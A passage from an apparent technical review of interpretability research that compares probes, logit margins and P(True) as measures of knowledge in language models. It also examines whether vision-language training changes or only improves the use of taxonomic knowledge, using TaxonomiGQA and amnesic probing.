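Suppose the question is which city the Empire State Building is in. The correct answers on the list are "New York City" and "NYC", with scores of 0.9 and 0.4. The incorrect ones are "Chicago" (0.5), "Boston" (0.2) and "Philadelphia" (0.1). Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. "NYC" scores below "Chicago", but the other five pairs are in the right order, so K = 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and K* = 0.

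K resembles AUC, except that it compares an answer only with other answers to the same question. Models are right more often about famous people, so a method could get a good AUC over a whole dataset by giving high scores to all answers about famous people and low scores to all answers about obscure ones, but this would not raise its K.

Gekhman and colleagues compare a probe on hidden states with three scores based on the model's output:

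- The probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- The same probability adjusted for length, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
- *P(True)*, for which they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct (A) or incorrect (B), and take the probability of "A".

By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score from its internal states ranks answers better than any score based on its output. The table shows a real case in which Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

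| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The model would most likely write "BMW". When it judged proposed answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" highly but gave "BMW Group" the same score. Only the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. But the probe scored both correct answers below 0.5, so anyone using it to accept or reject answers one at a time would have rejected all six. K depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

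### The gap in three models

The full study used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, each with a single answer that is hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each write 1,000 answers to every question, and a fourth model graded them. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among the 1,000, so the researchers added it.

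They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They used only questions the model had answered correctly. Otherwise, most of the correct answers would have come from questions the model could answer, and most of the incorrect ones from questions it couldn't. The probe might then have learned to distinguish those two kinds of questions instead of correct and incorrect answers.

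The probe had a higher K than every output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output-based score. The relative gap averaged 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama.

P(True) was the best of the three output-based scores in every combination, and it explains why Llama's gap was small. Llama could often recognise a correct answer that it was unlikely to write. Comparing the probe only with the probability of writing each answer would have made much more of Llama's knowledge look hidden.

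### Answers the models never wrote

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never wrote the reference answer, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. Counting only the cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01 lowers the figure to 7.2%. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, the model seems to have encoded these facts but cannot recall them.

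Luck explains little of this. For questions about spouses, the lists had more than 200 different answers on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

A more serious concern is that the probe may have learned in part to prefer answers that look like database entries. Its correct training examples all matched the wording of a database, while its incorrect ones came from answers sampled with high randomness. The reference answers came from the same database, so this preference would raise their ranking. Adding incorrect names from the database, such as other authors or other bus makers, would test for this preference.

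Using the probe to choose answers helped only slightly. When the models picked the most probable token at each step, they got 21.2% of questions right. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 answers gave 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe ranked highest gave 23.7%. When the list always included the reference answer, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues did not include P(True) in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the small gain requires access to hidden states.

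### Other studies of the gap

In an earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an answer a model had just written was correct. They found that information about correctness is concentrated in the hidden states at the tokens of the answer itself, such as the name of a city within a longer sentence. Probes that read those tokens generally detected errors better than token probabilities or P(True) did.

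A probe could detect errors from a model's uncertainty alone, even if the model doesn't know the right answer. So Orgad and colleagues also had models answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. They compared the probe's choices with the model's default answer, a random answer and the most frequent answer, but not with the most probable answer. In *Inside-Out*, choosing the most probable answer accounted for nearly half of the improvement over the default answer.

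Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, report a larger gap on a different kind of knowledge. They asked what a user's request calls for, and sorted requests by three yes/no distinctions:

- *Source:* whether the request needs information from outside, such as today's news.
- *Transformation:* whether it needs calculation or comparison.
- *World effect:* whether it asks for a change, such as a booking.

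A prediction counted as right only if it got all three. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, probes trained on 1,600 requests were right for 92.5–94.8% of 920 new requests. The same models, given the definitions and four worked examples, were right for only 54–69%.

Much of this gap may come from the number of examples. Choo and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests. These classifiers were right for 83–86% of the new requests. Even without using the tested models' hidden states, the best of them beat the models' own answers by 17 to 32 points, so having 1,600 examples instead of four was a large advantage. The examples also taught the researchers' conventions, such as counting "find a hotel" as asking for no change even if the user means to book one.

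The probes still did better than the text classifiers, by 7 to 9 points. The difference was larger on 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that gives the contents of a report titled "Current Stock" and then asks for a number from it. The probes got 58–62% of these right, and the text classifiers got 36–39%. The hidden states therefore contain information beyond the cues those classifiers used. But Choo and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' logits, and they note that other prompts might have produced better answers.

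*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods on the same minimal pairs, including pairs from COMPS. Probes scored highest, followed by direct comparison of sentence probabilities and then prompts. On syntax, probes scored 97% and prompts 56.1%. The prompts showed two numbered sentences and asked which was better, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "1" and "2". A model with a strong preference for "1" would score close to 50% on such a test whatever it knew about grammar.

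To check how much a probe could learn by itself, He and colleagues trained a second probe on random vectors, one for each sentence. This control can detect a probe that memorises sentences, but not one that learns from its training pairs which words go with which properties, because the random vectors don't indicate when two sentences share a word.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues examined the logits directly. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether the conclusion followed in each of 600 arguments, presented once with a valid conclusion and once with an altered, invalid one. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time.

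The *logit margin* is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was above zero in all 1,200 trials, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions. Ranking conclusions by their margin, which requires no training, separated valid from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe.

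An invented example with six conclusions shows how a model can rank well and answer badly:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 2.7 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.0 | YES | 1.3 | YES |
| Valid | 3.4 | YES | 0.7 | YES |
| Valid | 2.9 | YES | 0.2 | YES |
| Invalid | 3.1 | YES | 0.4 | YES |
| Invalid | 2.5 | YES | −0.2 | NO |
| Invalid | 1.9 | YES | −0.8 | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid–invalid pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. All six answers are YES, and three are right. Subtracting 2.7 from every margin doesn't change the ranking, but it makes five of the six answers right.

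The *threshold offset* is the distance between the typical margin and the point where the answer changes. The average margin is about 4.5 standard deviations above zero in the example, and it was 4.6 in Qwen3-0.6B. Villuri and colleagues chose the number to subtract the same way they trained the probe, always testing it on a held-out logical structure. Subtracting it raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Adjusting a model's scores this way is a form of *calibration*.

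The repair is good evidence that the model's margins already contained information about validity, because subtracting the same number from every margin cannot add any. The researchers did need outside information to choose the number. They used either labelled examples or the fact that half the conclusions were valid, and both worked equally well. Estimating the number from prompts with placeholder content raised accuracy only to 55.9%, and a number fitted to one wording worked less well on another.

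### What worked examples changed

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.9%, almost the same as subtracting one number from the margins. Villuri and colleagues found that the examples lowered the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, so about half the answers became NO. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on these trials. The examples therefore mostly moved the threshold and did little to improve the model's judgement of the arguments. Unlike subtraction, they also changed the order of the margins somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the margins with and without the examples.

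Written reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, well above what any threshold could achieve with the original margins, so the model probably worked out some answers it had not worked out before.

The offset also explains much of the effect of a prompt's wording on accuracy. Across 90 combinations of five models and different wordings, accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Within each model, the AUC of the margin varied much less than accuracy did.

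Arbitrary answer letters caused a different problem. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" meant that it did not, the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, ranking nearly every invalid conclusion above the valid ones. The model had evidently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letter to each group, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

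### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe can separate three cases:

| Case | Does the margin rank items well? | Does a probe? | Would a new threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concealed | No | Yes | No |
| Absent | No | No | No |

Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated on the logic task. Some information was also concealed, since the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. This difference fell to 0.010 in Qwen3-4B and 0.008 in Qwen3-8B. On the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, a probe trained on other structures was right 63.4% of the time.

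In the third case, "absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing beyond what the margin showed. The model might still solve the problem by writing out its reasoning, but it would then be computing an answer it did not already have.

Part of the probe's success on the logic task came from how plausible the conclusions were. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. They therefore built a second task in which the candidate answer alone gave no clue to whether it was correct. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another route with the same number of moves. A probe that read only the candidate position had an AUC of exactly 0.500, which is chance level.

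On routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to find. This shows that a probe does not find a hidden answer in every task where the model fails. On routes of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This result fits the paper's main conclusion less well. The margin was close to chance, so no threshold could have helped much, and the probe's lead was larger than on the logic task. Short routes are therefore closer to the concealed case than to the miscalibrated one.

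A probe can also outperform the margin by reading information that is irrelevant to the question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes could read almost everything about the scene from the hidden states. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly carried information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. When probes were given more of the logits, they could also predict the sphere's size and material. It is therefore normal for probes to read more from the hidden states than from two logits, and this suggests unused knowledge only if the extra information is relevant to the question.

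### When a model writes freely

A one-word answer has the advantage that its form does not reveal whether it is correct. When models wrote out the conclusions themselves, visible features, including the text's length and whether it was complete, rivalled the probes of Villuri and colleagues. For Qwen3-4B, with correctness judged by two other language models, the visible features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could have spotted many of the errors.

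The labelling method also mattered. Counting matching keywords marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, but only 5.5% passed the stricter judgement. Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's surface features, so a probe can predict them from those features. Villuri and colleagues conclude that this kind of test cannot show that the hidden states contained further information, but they do not rule it out.

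### How far the challenge reaches

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier studies call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their experiments support this for the logic task. It doesn't follow for *Inside-Out*, where the comparison already included a score of this kind. P(True) uses only the logits for "A" and "B", and the probability of "A" is

1 / (1 + exp(−(logit of "A" − logit of "B"))).

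This probability rises with the margin, so P(True) and the margin rank answers in the same order. Adding the same number to every margin does not change their order, so a threshold offset cannot affect K or explain the probe's advantage over P(True).

The tasks also differ, since the prompt in the logic task contains everything the model needs, while the questions in *Inside-Out* require rare facts from training. Model size alone does not explain why the gap nearly disappeared in one study and not in the other, because the models were of similar size, with 7 to 9 billion weights in *Inside-Out* and up to 8 billion in the logic task.

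The challenge does suggest ways *Inside-Out* may have overestimated the gap. Its P(True) prompt used letters as answers, and Qwen3-4B's reversed margins show that letters can distort a ranking. A complete reversal is unlikely, because P(True) did better than the other output-based scores, but the words "correct" and "incorrect" might have worked better than letters. The probe also learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the output-based scores had no training. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, including a classifier trained on the model's logits. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that a larger set of logits can carry a good deal of information.

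The same reasoning applies to error detection. AUC does not depend on a threshold either, and Orgad and colleagues compared their probes with output-based scores. But their models wrote free text, so visible features such as length and completeness might explain part of the result. These features probably reveal less about whether a short trivia answer is correct than about whether a written logical conclusion is, but a classifier given only the answers would settle the question.

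The gap reported in *Structured but Silent* is more open to doubt, because the paper compares probes only with written answers. The models' answers were almost as accurate as the probes on whether a request asks for a change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the answers were 98.0% accurate and the probe 99.2%. Most of the gap came from whether a request needs outside information, where the answers were 78.8% accurate and the probe 97.3%. A model that favoured one of the two labels would produce this pattern. Measuring the difference between the model's scores for the two labels, and choosing a threshold on the 1,600 training requests, would show how much of the gap remains after correcting for such a bias.

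Tests of property inheritance face the same risk. Rodriguez and colleagues count a probability of "Yes" above 0.5 as a yes, which is equivalent to a margin above zero. A model whose margins were all positive would extend "daxable" from birds to robins, penguins and screwdrivers. Judged by its yes/no answers, it would seem not to use the taxonomy at all, even if its margins were consistently higher for birds than for tools.

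## Comparing language models before and after training on images

If two models have the same knowledge but one does better on a task that requires it, that model uses the knowledge better. Developers often create suitable pairs by building a *vision-language model*, which accepts images as well as text, from an existing language model. They connect the language model to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and train the combination on captions and questions about pictures. This training often changes the language model's weights. The new model can still answer questions about text alone, so researchers can give both versions the same written test.

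Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven such pairs in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. Most earlier comparisons had found that training on images made no substantial difference to models' performance on language tasks or made it worse. Qin and colleagues thought an effect was most likely to appear in knowledge of word meanings, particularly taxonomy.

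### How TaxonomiGQA works

The test, TaxonomiGQA, starts from GQA, an existing set of questions about photographs. Each photograph comes with a list of the objects in it, their attributes and their relations. Qin and colleagues turned this material into a text-only test in three steps:

1. They used templates to turn each list into a written description of the scene, which might mention a dog on a yellow surfboard.
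2. They replaced the object in each question with its hypernyms. WordNet places dogs under canines, mammals, vertebrates and animals, so "Are there any dogs?" also becomes "Are there any mammals?"
3. For every question they wrote four negative ones, such as "Are there any fruits?", by naming something that is neither in the scene nor a hypernym of the original object.

The description mentions a dog but doesn't state that a dog is a mammal. To answer yes to the mammal question, a model has to supply that link from its own knowledge, as in the version of *Leap-Of-Thought* that left the link out.

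Qin and colleagues removed hypernyms that were too abstract, such as "entity". They also dropped questions where another object in the scene shared a hypernym with the object being asked about. Otherwise a cat elsewhere in the scene could have made "yes" the right answer to a question about mammals for the wrong reason. The test has 1,342 scenes, 9,334 original questions and 20,270 versions with a hypernym. Each of these 29,604 questions has four negatives, which makes 148,020 questions in all. They cover 276 pairs of a category and one of its members. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No".

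### Three ways to score the answers

A question and its four negatives form one item, and a model passes the item only if it gets all five right. Random guessing would pass one item in 32, or about 3%. Qin and colleagues report three scores:

- *Overall accuracy* is the share of all items that the model passes.
- *Conditional accuracy* is the share of hypernym items that it passes, counting only those whose original item it also passed.
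- *Hierarchical consistency* is the share of original items for which it passes the original and every hypernym version.

Suppose a model gets these results on an item about a dog and another about a cat, each with three hypernym versions:

| Object | Original | Lowest hypernym | Mammal | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Pass | Fail (canine) | Pass | Pass |
| Cat | Fail | Fail (feline) | Fail | Pass |

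The model passes four of the eight items, so its overall accuracy is 4/8. Conditional accuracy excludes the cat's hypernym items because the model fails the original cat item. That leaves the dog's three, and the model passes two of them, so its conditional accuracy is 2/3. Hierarchical consistency is 0 because the model fails at least one item in each row.

A model that passes the original dog item but fails on "canine" may lack the knowledge that a dog is a canine, or may have it and not use it. Conditional accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because passing the original item shows only that the model can read the description and answer a question about it. The researchers therefore needed a separate test of the taxonomy.

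### Results for the seven pairs

The image-trained model did better on TaxonomiGQA in six of the seven pairs. The exception was LLaVA-1.5, which is based on the language model Vicuna.

As a further check, Qin and colleagues used Rodriguez and colleagues' questions about invented properties, such as whether robins are daxable given that all birds are daxable. The last two columns of the table show accuracy on these questions.

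| Text-only model | Image-trained model | Image-trained model saw GQA in training? | Gain on TaxonomiGQA? | Invented properties, text-only | Invented properties, image-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 Vision | Unknown | Yes | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct | Unknown | Yes | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna | LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | No | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Mistral Instruct | LLaVA-NeXT | Yes | Yes | 0.69 | 0.78 |
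| Qwen2 | Molmo | No | Yes, among the largest | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | LLaVA-OneVision | Yes | Yes | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Qwen2.5-VL Instruct | No | Yes, among the largest | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Five of the seven pairs improved on the invented properties, but the exceptions were different from those on TaxonomiGQA. LLaVA-1.5, which had not improved there, improved the most on the invented properties. The wording may also have favoured the image-trained models. Qin and colleagues added "all" to the premise to make the inference stricter, which raised accuracy particularly for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision.

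Some pairs are less closely matched than others. Molmo had instruction training, unlike its partner, Qwen2. Instruction-trained models also did better on the COMPS questions with distractors, so Molmo's gain may have little to do with training on images.

The Llama pairs have the opposite problem, because the two models in each pair may not differ on text. *Llama Herd Expands*, a news article about the release of Llama 3.2, reports that the vision models respond to text exactly as Llama 3.1 does. If so, the two models in each pair should get the same scores, but one pair differs by 18 points on the invented properties. Either the weights are not quite the same, or something else differed between the runs, such as the software or the exact prompt. Until someone finds the cause, these two pairs are poor evidence about the effect of training on images.

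Without the Molmo and Llama pairs, four pairs remain. Three of them improved on TaxonomiGQA, and three improved on the invented properties, though not the same three.

### Exposure to the source questions

Three of the image-trained models had seen GQA during training, so they might have memorised which answers go with which questions. To test this, Qin and colleagues gave the image-trained models the original GQA questions without the description of the scene. Accuracy was between 49% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the description, it was between 89% and 99%.

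This makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but the models could still have learned from GQA how to handle this style of question. The comparison across pairs is better evidence against that, because Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo had the clearest gains without training on GQA, while LLaVA-1.5 had trained on it and did not improve. Practice with similar questions from other sources could still explain the gains, since this kind of training often includes answering questions about pictures.

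### Did the taxonomic knowledge change?

Qin and colleagues considered two explanations for the gain. The first is that training on images changes a model's taxonomic knowledge itself, which should be visible on any task. The second is that the knowledge stays largely the same but the model becomes better at using it. They looked for evidence of changed knowledge in three ways.

The most direct test was a second set of questions, TAXOMPS, such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" It covers the same 276 pairs as TaxonomiGQA. Each question again has four negatives, such as "Is it true that a cat is a vehicle?", making 1,380 questions in total, and a model must get all five right to pass. In every pair of models except the Llama pair without instruction training, the image-trained model did about as well as its text-only partner, and both did well.

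The other two comparisons use vectors that the models store for words. To compute the logit for a possible next token, a model multiplies its last hidden state by a vector for that token, called an unembedding vector. Qin and colleagues applied an existing method that transforms these vectors so that the angles between them reflect the hierarchy of categories. They then compared the models by *representational similarity analysis*, which works as follows:

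1. For one model, compute the similarity between the vectors for every pair of concepts.
2. Do the same for the other model.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities. It is 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order.

For example, the similarities in one model might be 0.8 for robin and sparrow, 0.3 for robin and salmon, and 0.2 for sparrow and salmon. If they are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 in the other model, the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. Comparing similarities instead of the vectors themselves works even if the two models use different coordinates.

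The correlation between the two models was at least 0.95 in all seven pairs. Qin and colleagues also compared each model with WordNet, using the distance between concepts in its hierarchy. The correlations with WordNet were between 0.38 and 0.43 and differed by no more than 0.01 within a pair, so training on images had not brought the vectors closer to WordNet's hierarchy.

The third comparison used embeddings, the vectors with which a model begins processing each token. For each category, such as bird, the researchers measured how much more similar its embedding was to that of a member, such as robin, than to those of four non-members on average. The difference was small in every model, from 0.02 to 0.06, and no image-trained model had a significantly larger difference than its text-only partner. In Qwen2.5-VL the difference was significantly smaller (0.03 against 0.04, p < 0.001).

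### What the null results can rule out

Failing to find a difference does not prove that two models have the same knowledge. To show that they do, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. TAXOMPS has only 276 items. If both models passed 80% of them and their errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend nearly 7 points in each direction. Related models' errors are probably not independent, which could narrow the interval, but a difference of several points might still go unnoticed.

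The negative examples in TAXOMPS may also be too easy. A model can reject "vehicle" as a category for cats because the two have little in common, without knowing exactly where cats belong. It may also link two words without knowing which is the broader category, and in some probing experiments this was harder to detect than the link. Qin and colleagues' published code includes a version of TAXOMPS with the two words swapped, but they did not use it in the paper.

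The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Both models in a pair started from the same weights, so their word vectors would be similar unless further training changed them a great deal. Each correlation also covered 100 concepts at a time, or 4,950 pairs of concepts, most of which are not a category and its member. A change limited to the concept pairs that TaxonomiGQA tests would hardly affect the correlation. The two lowest correlations, 0.95 and 0.96, belong to the Qwen2.5 and Molmo model pairs, which also had the clearest gains on TaxonomiGQA. This is some evidence that the vectors are related to the gains, but seven model pairs are too few to establish a trend.

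Neither kind of word vector includes what the layers between them compute. If a model's middle layers compute that a robin is a bird, training could improve that step without changing the vectors. TAXOMPS is the only one of the three tests that could detect such an improvement, so the comparison depends mostly on it.

A more sensitive analysis would take only the category pairs that both models get right on TAXOMPS and check whether the gain on TaxonomiGQA remains. If it does, missing knowledge of those links becomes a much less likely explanation. Qin and colleagues do not report this comparison, although both tests use the same 276 pairs.

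In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) conclude instead that many of the underlying language models lack taxonomic knowledge. They tested open-source models on about a million four-choice questions about pictures, using six taxonomies. They also trained a vision-language model on such questions, which made its answers to text-only questions about taxonomy more consistent. Qin and colleagues cite this work as support because most of its image-trained models did better than their text-only partners on four of five taxonomic tests. That result supports only the finding of a gain, not the claim that knowledge stayed the same. The two accounts may be compatible if models know everyday categories like "dog" and "animal" but lack finer biological ones.

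### Did the models use their knowledge better?

To see whether training on images improved how a model uses its knowledge, Qin and colleagues examined the hidden states of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL as they processed the TaxonomiGQA descriptions and questions. They examined only this pair, which was among those with the largest gains.

The researchers first kept only items in which all five right answers are no. For example, the scene might contain a brown dog, and the question might be whether there are any white mammals, or any white fruits. If the right answer were yes for mammals and no for fruits, the hidden states for the two questions might differ only because the model is preparing different answers. They also required the model to have passed the original item. This left 37,790 questions for Qwen2.5 and 40,145 for Qwen2.5-VL.

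The first analysis measured the similarity between the hidden state at "dog" in the description and the hidden state at "mammals" in the question. The researchers then subtracted the highest similarity between "dog" and any of the four negative words. For example, if the similarity is 0.6 for "mammals" and the highest for a negative word is 0.45, the difference is 0.15. They used logistic regression to test whether the model was more likely to pass items with a larger difference.

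The result is an odds ratio for each layer. The odds of passing are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double when the difference increases by one unit, and a ratio of 1 means there is no association. In both models the ratio was above 1 at most layers. It was often higher in Qwen2.5-VL than in Qwen2.5, where it sometimes fell below 1. The trend was much weaker when the researchers subtracted the average similarity to the negatives instead of the highest similarity.

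The second analysis used the last hidden state in the final layer, which the model turns into its answer. Qin and colleagues reduced each state to two numbers by *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then fitted a straight line to separate questions with a true hypernym, such as "canine" for a dog, from those with a false one, such as "bird". The error is higher when questions fall on the wrong side of the line or too close to it. According to their project page, *Vision and Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge*, the error was 0.36 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.52 for Qwen2.5.

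The two analyses fit the deployment hypothesis, since the models differ when the words occur in a task. But two directions capture only a small part of a hidden state, and Qwen2.5 may separate the questions just as well along another direction. Training a probe on the whole state and testing it on categories missing from its training data would compare the models more fairly, and would help rule out the possibility that the probe only learns which words are typical hypernyms.

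Restricting the data to items with five "no" answers creates another difficulty, because a model can pass these items without using the taxonomy. Suppose the only animal in the scene is a brown dog, and the question is whether there are any white mammals. A model that knows dogs are mammals should check the dog's colour and answer "no". A model that doesn't know this should find no mammals and also answer "no". Only items where the right answer about mammals is "yes" require the taxonomy, and the analyses leave these out.

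### A change in the tendency to answer yes

A general preference for one answer also affects a model's scores on TaxonomiGQA. A model that always answers yes fails every item, because the right answer to every negative question is no. A model that always answers no passes about 40% of items, since 59,515 of the 148,020 questions belong to items with five no answers. Its conditional accuracy is 100%, because it passes an original item only if all five right answers are no, and the hypernym versions of that item then have five no answers too.

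So an image-trained model could improve without using the taxonomy any better. Suppose a text-only model's logit margins for yes over no are 3.0 for "Are there any mammals?" and 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5 for the four questions whose correct answer is no. The mammal question has the highest margin, but the model answers yes to four questions and fails the item. If training on images lowered all five margins by 2, the model would pass. The change would correct a threshold offset like the one in Qwen3-0.6B's answers about logic. In other items the text-only model's margins might be too low, and raising them would help.

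The explanation is untested, because Qin and colleagues did not try other thresholds and neither the paper nor its appendices report how often each model answered yes.

Some of the results count against a large shift that affects every question. TAXOMPS also uses yes/no questions with four negatives, so such a shift should have changed the scores there too, unless the margins were too large for it to matter. Qwen2.5 passed almost as many of the original items with five "no" answers as Qwen2.5-VL did, so it did not simply answer "yes" to everything. But the tendency to answer "yes" may depend on the words in the question. A broad term such as "animal" might get more "yes" answers than "dog", and training on images could reduce that effect.

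The invented properties give more reason for concern. Each question about them has one negative, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. Vicuna and both text-only Llama models scored 0.50 or 0.51. They may have been guessing, but they may also have answered nearly every question the same way, in which case a new threshold alone could have raised their scores.

Researchers could check this with little new work. The published code saves every answer, so they could count how often each model answered yes. They would then need the margins to see whether the question about mammals ranks above its four negatives more often after training on images. If it does, that would be much better evidence of deployment.

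### Whether the images caused the gain

Qin and colleagues also looked for a reason images might help. Horses and other equines look alike, so pictures might strengthen the link between "horse" and "equine". Vertebrates include fish and birds, which look very different, so pictures should help less with that category.

To measure visual similarity, they used photographs from a separate collection called THINGS. Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder turned each photograph into a vector. For each pair, they compared the vectors for photographs of the member (such as horse) with the average vector for photographs of the category (equine). They then tested whether this similarity predicted conditional accuracy, using a regression that let the effect differ between categories.

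Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate when visual similarity was higher. The slope, which is the expected rise in accuracy for each unit of similarity, was 0.52 (standard error 0.19, p < 0.01) for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.23 (standard error 0.17, p = 0.18) for the text-only Qwen2.5. The effect was strong for visually uniform categories such as "band" and weaker for diverse ones such as "animal".

Only one of the slopes is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two differ. The difference between them is 0.29, and its standard error would be about 0.25 if the two estimates were independent, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Both estimates use the same kinds of questions, and a direct test that took this into account might be more precise. The researchers also chose questions on which Qwen2.5-VL had done better than Qwen2.5, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

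Things that look alike often have similar descriptions. "Equine" is also a narrower category than "animal" and closer to "horse" in the taxonomy. Any of these differences could make a question easier for a model never trained on images. To isolate the effect of visual similarity, a researcher would have to compare category pairs that are equally close in the taxonomy and in text but differ in how similar they look.

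A larger problem is that the image-trained models were also trained on more text. Their extra training included captions, questions and answers, and this text might have been enough to improve their scores. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training language models on the text alone.

To separate the effect of images from that of extra text, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair also received the images that went with the text, while the other received blank padding of the same length. Average scores on 15 language tests were similar. In the largest pair, the model with images did better on some spatial tasks described only in words, including navigation and finding where objects are. This suggests that images can improve performance on text without extra text, at least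 for spatial tasks. Wu and colleagues did not test taxonomy, and their models with images received them from the start of training, whereas TaxonomiGQA used ready-made language models.

Training on images may not help even with a task that seems to call for a picture. Singh, He and Linzen (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026) gave models computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line and asked them to count each shape. The image-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral did much better when they saw the finished drawing. With only the code, they did no better than their text-only partners, and probes found no more information about the shapes in their hidden states. Qwen2.5-VL's gain on TaxonomiGQA is therefore unlikely to come from a general ability to visualise what it reads. Pictures might still teach a model which things belong together, or the accompanying questions might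 teach it to connect a category with an object in a description.

An intervention can test whether a model uses something it gained from images. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the direction that separates a model's average vector for text from its average vector for images, and removed it from the hidden states while the model read text. In the vision-language model Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy by more than 27 points on a navigation task but not on logical expressions. In the text-only LLaMA-7B, removing the same direction lowered navigation accuracy by only 2 points. However, a similar intervention considerably worsened the performance of text-only Qwen models on spatial tasks, so training on images seems to have strengthened something those models already used. Zhang and colleagues did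 not test taxonomy. A corresponding test would be to remove such a direction from Qwen2.5-VL and check whether its advantage on TaxonomiGQA disappears while its TAXOMPS score stays the same.

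## Interventions that test whether stored knowledge is used

If a model uses a piece of information to answer a question, changing that information inside the model should change the answer in a predictable way. Suppose a hidden state contains the information that a robin is a bird. An experimenter can erase this information and see whether the model's answers get worse, or replace it with the opposite and see whether a "yes" turns into a "no". Replacement is the stricter test because the experimenter predicts a particular answer, whereas erasure can make answers worse just by damaging the hidden state.

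### Erasing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical information from BERT as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
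4. Have BERT predict missing words from the edited hidden states, and measure how far its accuracy falls.

To measure general damage, they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for five properties, in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | BERT before | BERT after erasing | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
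| Part of speech | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
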